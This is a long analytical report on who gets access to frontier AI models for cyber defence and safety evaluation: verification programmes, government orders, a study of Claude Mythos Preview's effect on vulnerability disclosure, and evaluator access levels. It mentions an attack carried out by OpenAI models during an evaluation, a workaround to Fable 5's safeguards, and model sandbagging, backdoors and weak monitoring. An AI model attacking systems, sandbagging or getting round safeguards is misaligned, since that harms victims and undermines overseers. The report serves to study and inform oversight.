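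Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack by an AI system that took thousands of separate actions. Hugging Face's team wanted to use other AI models to work out what the attacker had done from a log of more than 17,000 events, which meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands and pieces of exploit code. The model providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the safeguards, in Hugging Face's words, "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

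The team switched to GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, ran it on Hugging Face's own computers, and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the days such work usually takes. Hugging Face did not name the models that had refused, and Fortune (2026) referred only to an unnamed model from a leading US company. A later account, *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, identified them as Claude Opus and Claude Fable. OpenAI (2026), whose models had carried out the attack, said the incident happened during a model evaluation.

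Hugging Face has an interest in promoting open-weight models, since its business is sharing them, but its complaint is modest. It said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models, and it advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

Verification might have prevented the problem, but only if Hugging Face had obtained it in advance. Anthropic now lists incident response and malware analysis under Defense Access, but a two-day review, though quick for a bug bounty hunter, is very long for a company with an intruder in its systems. Even with verification, Hugging Face would have had to send the log to someone else's computers. Hugging Face considered it an advantage of GLM-5.2 that the attacker's data, and the stolen credentials mentioned in it, stayed within the company. For that reason, a security team could reasonably prefer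 a model it runs itself even if it had permission to use Claude.

### How users lose permission

Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at any time, in its "sole discretion", if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI says an individual can lose Daybreak approval by turning off the required security settings or removing their only physical key. To regain approval after correcting the settings, the person has to verify their identity again and may have to go through another review.

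In August 2026, OpenAI withdrew Trusted Access for Cyber from users who had apparently done nothing wrong. On 19 August, users in a thread on its community forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, reported losing their approval without warning. One had passed verification eight days earlier, another had used the programme for more than a month, and a third had lost access after one day. The verification page looked as if they had never applied.

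OpenAI replied in the thread that a technical issue had affected "a limited set of users", who would need to verify again. On its help page, it gave a slightly different explanation, saying that it had corrected a problem in its verification process and then removed access from the affected accounts, which it called "our error". This suggests that OpenAI had found a fault in how it approved those accounts and deliberately cut them off, though it did not say what the fault was.

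Verifying again did not work for everyone. Some users passed Persona's identity check but OpenAI still rejected them, and after three attempts the page would not let them start another. The user who had been in the programme for more than a month reported that support staff had confirmed the technical issue, told them to reapply, and then said they could not change the new rejection. At the time, OpenAI stated that Daybreak verification allowed no retries or appeals. It now allows another attempt in some cases, but support staff still cannot overrule a decision or explain the checks behind it.

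In another thread, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a researcher described the same contradiction between the two checks. The researcher reported working for a large company and being verified instantly by Anthropic. If this is true, the two developers reached opposite conclusions about the same person.

Forum posts are weak evidence of how common this was, because people whose access still worked had little reason to post. OpenAI published no count, and some users may have failed a requirement they did not know about. But OpenAI's apology confirms the central complaint, and its help pages confirm that users could not appeal. A researcher halfway through a project could not reach anyone with the power to correct a mistake.

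### The order to cut off foreign nationals

Governments can also withdraw permission, even from users the developer has approved. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the order came from the Commerce Department (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order (3)*, 2026). Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. According to DW, Fable 5 was open to the public, while Mythos 5 was mostly restricted to vetted organisations.

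The order even covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. An online service does not normally know its users' nationalities, so cutting off only foreign users at a few hours' notice would have been very difficult. Vetted organisations lost Mythos 5 along with everyone else, but Anthropic's other models stayed available.

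The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration and found that it had exposed a few minor flaws, all previously known, which other public models could find without any workaround. It argued that if every developer had to recall models over such a narrow weakness, almost all new releases would stop.

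This account is one-sided, because Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake and the government did not set out its evidence in the letter. Anthropic conceded that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible at present, and that someone would probably find a way to defeat the safeguards broadly in the future. It also accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

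The government restored access in two steps. About two weeks after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", as Fortune (2026) reported. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to customers the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). In return, Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its cyber safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government, according to MeriTalk.

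The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This makes sense if the government trusted a short list of approved organisations more than the safeguards on a public model. The arrangement meant that permission depended on both the government's list and Anthropic's. OpenAI came under similar pressure that month when it was asked to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

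### What the June executive order asks

Ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump had signed an executive order on the security risks of advanced AI. It told officials to design a framework under which developers can do three things before they release a powerful model. Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) reproduces the wording:

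- A developer can ask the government whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model".
- If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
- The developer can work with the government to choose those partners.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which carries out electronic spying and protects sensitive government networks, decides which models count. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the decision relies on a classified process for testing cyber capabilities, and the framework was due by 1 August 2026.

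All of this is voluntary. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the executive order encourages early access but does not require it. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause under which the order cannot be read to create a mandatory licence or advance clearance. A developer may therefore decline to take part and still release its model.

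Another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), warned that developers could in practice come to feel obliged to follow the arrangement. That June, the government stopped access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with export controls, a separate power that does not depend on a developer's consent. This supports the warning, because it gives other developers a strong reason to volunteer.

The 30 days could also use up part of the defenders' head start. In the race between discovery and repair described earlier, if repairs take four months, shortening the head start from six months to five raises the attackers' chance of winning from 34% to 41%. The loss would be smaller if the government spent the month finding flaws and passing them on, which is at least possible because the executive order provides for a clearinghouse to share vulnerabilities.

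Choosing partners jointly may matter more than the delay, because it gives the government a say in which companies and researchers get a new model first. Anthropic's joint review of applications for Specialized Access works similarly, although Anthropic does not say that the review follows from the executive order.

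## What early access to Claude Mythos Preview changed

A few large companies had Claude Mythos Preview months before most others, and companies in China could not get it at all. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) used this difference to estimate the effect of access. It compared the security flaws that companies with and without the model published before and after Project Glasswing began on 7 April 2026.

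The study covers 177,104 vulnerabilities that became public between January 2024 and October 2026. All but 720 are in the CVE catalogue, and those 720 appear only in China's national database. Mosk linked the entries to other public records to find out whose software had each flaw, who found it and whether attackers used it.

### How the study isolates the effect of access

Mosk used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another. A simple count before and after the launch would not be enough, because other AI models were improving at the same time and companies without Mythos Preview might have published more flaws too.

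Suppose a company with access goes from 30 published flaws a month to 75, a factor of 2.5. Over the same months, a company without access goes from 10 to 12.5, a factor of 1.25. If the first company would otherwise have grown at the same rate as the second, access doubled its output (2.5 / 1.25 = 2).

Mosk's main equation does this for many companies at once:

log(1 + N) = company's usual level + effect of the month + β × access.

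N is the number of flaws in a company's products that became public that month. "Access" is 1 if the company had Mythos Preview that month and 0 if it did not, so β measures the extra growth that came with access. Using the logarithm compares growth rates, and adding 1 to N keeps the logarithm defined when N is 0.

The group with access has 13 firms: the twelve launch participants, including Anthropic, and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, which could not join at any stage because Anthropic had barred Chinese-owned companies from all its models since September 2025. Mosk also compared the 13 with 26 large firms from outside China, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel. That comparison has to stop in May 2026 because Anthropic did not name the organisations it added in June.

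### More flaws, including serious ones

With the Chinese firms as the comparison group, the estimate of β was 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.19, firms with access published about 120% more flaws than they would have if their output had grown at the Chinese firms' rate. For an average firm that had been publishing 29 a month, this means about 36 more a month.

High-impact flaws, which could do the most damage to a system, rose by about 150%. Flaws that an attacker could use over a network without an account roughly doubled, as did flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check. This second increase suggests that the firms were also finding flaws other than the memory errors that AI detects most easily.

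The median time between reserving a catalogue number for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22. Publishing a backlog would have raised the median, so the firms were not just clearing out old reports either.

The size of the effect depends a good deal on the comparison.

| Mosk's comparison | Estimated change in flaws published |
|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms, to September 2026 | +120% |
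| The same, allowing the 13 firms their own growth trend since 2024 | +99% |
| Only the 27 best-known Chinese technology firms | +90% |
| 267 Chinese firms, with a separate effect for Claude Opus 4.6 | +63% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms, to May 2026 | +40% |
| 267 Chinese firms, with a pretend launch in April 2025 | −3% |

The last row is a check on the method. Nothing happened in April 2025, and the method correctly finds no effect.

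The 40% estimate covers only the first two months of access, which may explain much of the difference from the 120% estimate. The gap with the Chinese firms was still modest then, about 27% above its February level in April and 68% above it in May, and it widened further from June.

The row for Claude Opus 4.6 matters more for the argument about access. Anthropic released that model in February 2026 and sold it to the public, so the 13 firms needed no special permission to use it. When Mosk allowed for a change in February, the estimated effect of Mythos Preview fell to 63%. The two effects are hard to separate, because several launch partners were already using Mythos Preview in March. Still, some of the rise may be due to Opus 4.6, a better model that any non-Chinese company could buy.

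The plain average rose from 29 flaws per firm each month to 116, a bigger jump than the main estimate. The two largest firms dominate that average, while the main estimate gives proportional growth at each firm equal weight. Microsoft went from about 100 flaws a month before the launch to 592 between June and September, and Google went from 70 to 671, while the Linux Foundation's count barely changed.

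Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) shows the same surge. It counted only high- and critical-severity flaws from notable organisations and found about 1,500 in June, more than 3.5 times the highest month before Mythos Preview. A later count by Epoch AI (2026) put July at about 2,500. These counts have no comparison group, and OpenAI was running a similar effort by then, so they can't show how much of the surge came from Mythos Preview.

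### Who found the extra flaws

The firms' own security teams found many of the new flaws, as would be expected if access caused the rise. The average firm's internal finds rose from about 4 a month to 32. But flaws found by outsiders also rose, from 18 a month to 54, and the rest have no named finder in public records. Internal teams account for only about a third of the total increase, or two fifths if flaws that a company lists without crediting anyone count as internal.

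Public AI models may also explain the rise in outside finds. Independent researchers had no access to Mythos Preview, but public models may have helped them find more flaws in the most widely used software. Most of the outside increase came from people who had not been credited with a flaw in 2024. Some "outside" finders did have access, since the category includes participants who reported flaws in each other's products. The eightfold rise in internal finds is better evidence that access had an effect, though it is smaller in absolute terms than the headline figure.

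### Weaknesses in the comparison

Anthropic chose the firms, which include some of the largest software makers in the world. Such firms have big security teams and might have pulled ahead in 2026 anyway. Mosk found no sign that they were pulling ahead before March, but no test can rule out that they learned to use other AI tools at about the same time.

The Chinese firms are very different. They published an average of 0.6 flaws a month each, and five of them, led by the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for about two thirds of the group's flaws. Many of the rest published nothing in most months, and a company with no flaws to report can't double the number it publishes. This is a reason to prefer the 90% estimate, which uses only the better-known firms.

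Chinese law also restricts disclosure. Since 2021, companies have had to report flaws to a ministry within two days, and researchers may not publish details before a fix exists. If the authorities had tightened these rules in April 2026, Chinese disclosures would have fallen and the effect of access would have looked larger than it was. Instead, the number of flaws that Chinese vendors published themselves rose from 46 to 62 a month, and more independent researchers were credited on Chinese products. Mosk acknowledges that the authorities could have withheld flaws that never reached any public database.

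The problem with the non-Chinese group is that some of its members may have had the model. Cloudflare is one of the 26, but in May Anthropic cited it as an example of how much Glasswing's partners had found. Oracle, also among the 26, went from 28 flaws a month to 719 after the June expansion. It may have gained access then or used other models. If several of the 26 already had Mythos Preview in April, the 40% figure is too low.

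By 22 May, Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious, but Mosk's data contain no published flaw in its products for April or May. A company that runs its own online service can fix it without telling anyone, because customers have nothing to install. A count of published flaws therefore leaves out nearly all the bugs such companies find.

### Repair at the large vendors

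Finding more flaws could have overwhelmed the people who fix them. Mosk tested this with reports from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors and publishes each one after the vendor ships a fix. The firms with access took no longer to fix these flaws than before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%.

Before they had access, though, the firms fixed only 28% of these flaws within 90 days of the report, so keeping the same pace still meant taking several months to fix most flaws.

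The next step, in which Linux distributions such as Debian and Ubuntu pass fixes for other people's software on to users, was much quicker. The distributions' security teams did not have Mythos Preview, yet they typically shipped a fix one day after a flaw became public, both before and after the launch.

All these figures leave out flaws that nobody has fixed or published. Anthropic reported on 22 May that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, most of them in the first month. Mosk's main estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms. The plain averages imply about 1,100 a month, or 6,700 in half a year, but these include flaws of every severity. Some of the missing flaws were probably in services like Cloudflare's, and others probably had not yet been fixed.

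The 10,000 figure is hard to check because the partners made the count and have not published most of the flaws. A more concrete example is Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

The study can show that large firms repaired more flaws, but not how many computers running their software became safer, because Mosk has no data on whether users installed the fixes.

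### What happened to outside researchers

Bug bounty hunters and other independent researchers often search large companies' software for flaws. After April, some of those companies were looking for the same flaws and had a model that the researchers could not use.

Mosk followed 7,237 people and teams who had found at least one flaw in 2024 and did not work for any of the 13 firms. For each, Mosk calculated what share of their 2024 findings was in those firms' code. Adjusting for each person's usual output, researchers who had worked only on that code reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch than researchers who had not worked on it at all. They also reported about two and a half times as many flaws in other non-Chinese companies' code. They were as likely as before to report at least one flaw in a given month, so they did not leave the field.

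The numbers behind these percentages are small. Most researchers have no credited finding in a typical month. For the 981 who had done more than half their work on the 13 firms' code, the drop is about one fewer credited flaw per researcher every two years.

The 57% is also a relative figure, so it does not mean that specialists' own reports fell by that much. The number of flaws in these firms' code found by at least one finder from 2024 roughly doubled, while the number found only by newcomers quadrupled. Specialists' share may have fallen because of newcomers using public AI models as well as the companies' own teams. Part of the decline may have begun before Mythos Preview, because the specialists' advantage in this code was already shrinking during 2025.

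If displaced researchers did move to other software, that software benefited even though its makers could not run the model. The researchers may have benefited less. Mosk did not measure their earnings, but changes in the rewards companies offer suggest that the work now pays less. Six months is also a short time for detecting whether researchers are leaving the profession.

### Attacks on the newly published flaws

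Publishing a flaw tells attackers about it, so a surge in disclosures could lead to more attacks. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the 13 firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, this share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms. The share that attackers were already exploiting on the day of publication fell by about 70%.

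Both before and after the launch, the firms published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. The share of flaws exploited fell because the firms published more flaws in total. If a firm publishes 200 flaws instead of 100 and attackers still use two, the share falls from 2% to 1%, but its customers face as many attacks as before.

This is still moderately good news, because there is no evidence that attackers used the additional flaws. They had the opportunity, since public exploit code grew roughly in line with disclosures. The new flaws also scored no lower than earlier ones on a standard measure of how likely a flaw is to be exploited.

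Mosk's results do not yet show that early repair prevented attacks. If firms were finding flaws that attackers would otherwise have used, the number of zero-day attacks should eventually fall. Mosk found no fall. However, one would be hard to detect so soon, because before April attackers had probably already prepared most of the exploits they used that summer, and the 13 firms together have only about four zero-days a month.

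The estimates are also less certain than the ones for disclosures. In the three-month comparison, attackers exploited only eight of the Chinese firms' flaws, compared with 59 at the firms with access. Attacks on Chinese products come to light much later, a median of 175 days after publication, so a one-month window misses most of them. The comparison with the 26 non-Chinese firms showed a similar fall over three months but no significant fall over one month. Mosk calls the decline in the share "suggestive rather than established". The counts rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall.

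### Access and money

Mosk's study measures the effect of access to Mythos Preview but cannot show whether the credits mattered, because the 13 firms had permission to use the model and could use Anthropic's credits, while the Chinese firms had neither. Measuring the effect of the credits would require comparing approved firms that received them with approved firms that paid.

Most of the 13 could easily have paid the list price, so they would probably have published about as many flaws if Anthropic had charged them from the start. Free use may still have encouraged some teams to start sooner or search more widely.

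Epoch AI suggested in June, however, that the surge in disclosures could come partly from a sharp rise in spending on searches. Earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and a company that runs far more searches will find more with any capable model. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's clearest advantages in this work were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious, both of which save people time.

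This explanation would weaken the case for restricting access more than the case for funding. If organisations could have found most of the same flaws by spending more on a public model, those without early access could have had much of the benefit.

### The backlog in open-source software

Anthropic also used its models to search open-source software for flaws, and it publishes the results on a dashboard. The dashboard omits flaws that partners find in their own products, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out, so it covers largely different work from what Mosk's 13 firms describe.

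Claude first identifies possible flaws, called candidates. Six outside security firms try to reproduce them, judge how serious they are and write reports for the maintainers. Anthropic also sends some reports straight to maintainers without this check. By 2 November 2026, according to Anthropic (2026), Claude had identified 37,966 candidates, and the firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, including 3,225 that the firms had not checked.

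Comparing these figures with earlier ones shows the backlog. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the numbers for 22 May. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), written for the security firm VulnCheck, gives them for early September.

| | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
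| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,300 | 5,087 |
| Patched, on the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Share of reports patched | 6% | 18% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | About 1,900 | 4,458 |

The September total for reports comes from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of each finding the company has reported or plans to report. Anthropic has since removed some duplicates from its counts, so the earlier figures may be slightly high. Between September and November, maintainers patched about 200 more flaws but received about 2,800 more reports, and the backlog more than doubled.

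Reports also wait in a queue before they reach maintainers. Only 1,862 of the 6,009 confirmed findings had gone out as reviewed reports, so as many as 4,100 may still be waiting. Some of these will be duplicates or flaws that someone else had already reported. Anthropic says limited capacity has kept it from passing on many confirmed flaws.

### VulnCheck's criticism

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a harsher account of the same ledger, contrasting 37,966 findings with 217 marked as fixed, only 15 more than in September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) lists the ledger's other entries: 4,866 reported to maintainers, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn.

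The figure of 217 repairs is probably too low. It counts only entries with the status "fixed", while the dashboard's 629 includes every fix that maintainers released after a report, whether or not they replied to it. VulnCheck's own research supports a higher figure, because it traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic, and companies and projects usually publish an entry together with a fix. Dividing the fixes by all 37,966 candidates is also unfair to the maintainers, who had heard about only 5,087.

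The number of duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic delayed reporting them. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that describes the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, so the rise shows poor record-keeping more than delay. Garrity's September review has better evidence of delay, since maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them.

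The criticism of the findings' quality is stronger. Anthropic reports a true-positive rate of 94.2%, but this covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed, about 17% of the total. It also counts real bugs that had already been reported and bugs that maintainers do not intend to fix. According to Garrity, among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Maintainers handle serious reports first, so an exaggerated rating wastes their time.

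cURL had a particularly poor experience. Of 34 published reports from Anthropic, its maintainer found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity, with nine still to assess. cURL is one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, so it should have few real flaws left and a high share of false alarms. In late October the project began taking reports of low and medium severity only in public, because of what it called an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

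VulnCheck also notes that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 flaws it traced to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was overstated. The number fits the opposite view equally well, because a programme that finds flaws before attackers do will produce a list of flaws that attackers never used.

VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its reviews by promoting its products, which may explain some of the tone. Its central complaint still holds after the corrections, because even by Anthropic's count, maintainers had patched only one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

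### How quick repair and a backlog can both be true

Large vendors mostly fix their own code. They have paid security staff, can test a change against the whole product, and decide when to release it. An open-source maintainer may be a volunteer who receives a stranger's report about code someone else wrote years ago. By 22 May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

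How quickly vulnerabilities get patched seems to depend less on the choice of model than on who owns the code. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a scanning tool for business customers, the tool's users patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with Claude Opus 4.7, a public model. Over several months, open-source maintainers patched 97 of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them, many of which Mythos Preview had found. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to the businesses fixing their own code.

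The two sets of figures also measure different things. Mosk's repair data includes a flaw only after the vendor has fixed it, while Anthropic's count includes it once the maintainer receives the report. Repair times based only on fixed flaws leave out those still waiting for a fix, so the large vendors may have a backlog of their own that no outsider can see. Anthropic's average of two weeks to patch a serious open-source flaw has the same limitation, because it can cover only the flaws that maintainers had already patched.

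Better checking would also shorten the backlog, because many of the reports in it don't describe a dangerous flaw. KIberblick, a German site, runs its own AI search for flaws and confirms each finding before a maintainer sees it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. But the programme is tiny, the figures are self-reported, and nobody has shown that equally careful checking is practical for 38,000 candidates.

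## Which outsiders can test a model for dangerous capabilities

Defenders with early access to Mythos Preview used it to find and fix flaws. A dangerous-capability evaluation instead aims to find out how much harm someone could do with a model. Defenders can stop once they have a useful answer, but evaluators also have to work out why a model failed to give one. The model may lack the skill, a safeguard may have blocked the answer, or the test may have been poor. The model may also have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

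### What a test of the public model measures

Anyone with an account can test a public model, but the result combines the model's skill with the effect of its safeguards:

success rate = share of requests that get past the safeguards × success rate on those requests.

Suppose a model completes 5% of a set of attack tasks. Its safeguards might block 90% of the requests while the model succeeds at half of the rest (0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05). Or the safeguards might block nothing, and the model might be bad at attacks. An attacker who got around the safeguards would raise the success rate only in the first case, from 5% to 50%.

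Counting refusals helps separate the two cases, but it misses answers that the model has weakened without indicating it. In the August test of OpenAI's models described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of advanced attack requests with its ordinary safeguards on. An outsider with access only to the public version could have measured that figure and still known little about how capable the model is.

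The public version of a model is the right one for testing some things, such as how well the safeguards hold up, but evaluators may need a version with fewer safeguards to measure the model's capabilities. It also helps them to see the model's reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering, because this can show whether it was unable to do a task or decided not to. Technical information, such as the standing instructions the developer gives the model, helps them interpret a failure. Evaluators also need weeks, because they often have to design a good test for the particular model and run it again when something breaks.

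### Three dimensions of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts what outside evaluators need into model access, model information and time. It divides model access into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator sends requests and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view inside the model and the ability to fine-tune it. White-box access adds a full view of the model's activations (the internal numbers it computes for each request) and gradients (which show how changing each parameter would change the output).

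The paper then combines the three dimensions into access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model access** | Black-box, with the model's reasoning, versions without safety training, and filters that the evaluator can switch off | Grey-box, with fine-tuning, token probabilities and the filters' responses | White-box, with activations, gradients and direct access to the filters |
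| **Information** | Standing instructions, tools, outline of training topics, how the safeguards work | Tool settings, detailed description of the developer's own tests | Contents of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts |
| **Time** | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| **Might suit** | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step-changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

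Evaluators with deeper access to a model may need much less money to test it. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only read answers needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.9999^30,000 ≈ 0.95). At 2.4 cents per short test, the figure calculated earlier for Claude Fable 5.2, those attempts cost about $720, most of a $1,000 grant. An evaluator who can see how likely the model was to choose each token could estimate the chance of that answer from far fewer requests. The saving is smaller in practice because a dangerous answer can be worded in many ways.

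One kind of access often cannot make up for the lack of another. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Evaluators with only black-box access would find a backdoor very hard to detect, even if they had the full training data. Extra information is also less useful to an evaluator who has only a week to read it.

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. Researchers have used token probabilities to work out details of a model's design, and an evaluator's notes on how to beat the safeguards would help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of this risk by keeping the model on their own servers and logging what evaluators do. They argue that AL2 is already feasible. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had piloted white-box access on a closed model, but they relied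 on public information, and private arrangements may have gone further.

### Where four kinds of outsider stand

| | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Credit recipient** | Public model with its safeguards | Published documents | Up to a year, but only after release |
| **Verified defender** | Some safeguards lifted for approved security work | Published documents and user guidance | As long as the approval lasts |
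| **Contracted evaluator** | Often an unreleased model or lowered safeguards, sometimes with the reasoning | From one chapter of a report to most internal records | From about a week to several months |
| **Government institute** | Unreleased models, with filters off in some tests | Details of how some safeguards work | Less than a week in one case, up to 30 days under the June executive order |

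A credit recipient has less model access and information than an evaluator at AL1, partly because the grants exclude unreleased models, but has far more time than most professional evaluators. A verified defender has model access closer to AL1, but only for cybersecurity, and learns little more than a credit recipient about how the developer trained and tested the model.

Evaluators who get the right model may have very little time with it. AISI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. Under the June order, developers can offer the US government 30 days, which would be about 21 business days, just over the AL1 minimum.

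### Who has the deepest access

AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, both funded by taxpayers, have had unusually deep access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards. The companies have let them test several versions of the filters and have shared details such as known weaknesses and the scores the filters gave. The companies take part voluntarily, so the institutes' access still depends largely on what each company agrees to.

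METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, probably has the broadest access to a developer's internal information. In a four-week pilot that METR ran in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the pilot.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access much like that of its own risk assessment staff. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have company computers, office space and access to internal systems, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent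 chez Anthropic*. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the six are doing.

METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It is currently in the lowest tier, so it has weaker publication rights than METR despite studying one of the most serious dangers.

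Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires expertise and independence, and rules out evaluators that hold shares in the company. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. A regulator sends the bank's examiners, whereas Anthropic picked METR itself. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations. Reuters notes, however, that Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their reviewers.

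Money is a smaller obstacle for METR than for most outsiders. In August, METR reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months. It has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free model access and credits from them. Other evaluators are businesses, such as Irregular, a security testing company, and Faculty, Accenture's AI unit. AI developers are presumably their paying clients, which may make it harder for them to publish bad news about a developer, but they also have reputations to protect.

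### What METR saw and what it could show

METR's October review of Anthropic's August risk report shows that readers of the public version can miss important evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read the internal version for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They were less impressed by the safeguards, and examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

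Someone who read only the public report would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring. They can now correct for this by trusting METR, but they cannot examine the examples themselves. METR's view was also limited, because its review was fairly light and based only on the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither.

METR had much better access for its next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Over eleven weeks, it examined internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed researchers. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It acknowledged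 that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. The concern is reasonable, but it also suits a company with competitors, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted material it covers.

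In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This willingness to disagree with its host is good evidence of METR's independence. But another expert who doubts METR's conclusion would need Anthropic's permission to examine the redacted evidence.

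### What the EU Code requires

Unlike private arrangements, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice offers outside evaluators a published commitment to free access. The Code, released in July 2025, is a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Its safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

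The commitment to free access is in Measure 3.5, which covers monitoring after a model goes on the market. Companies that sign agree to give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators "adequate free access" to:

- the most capable version of the model on the market
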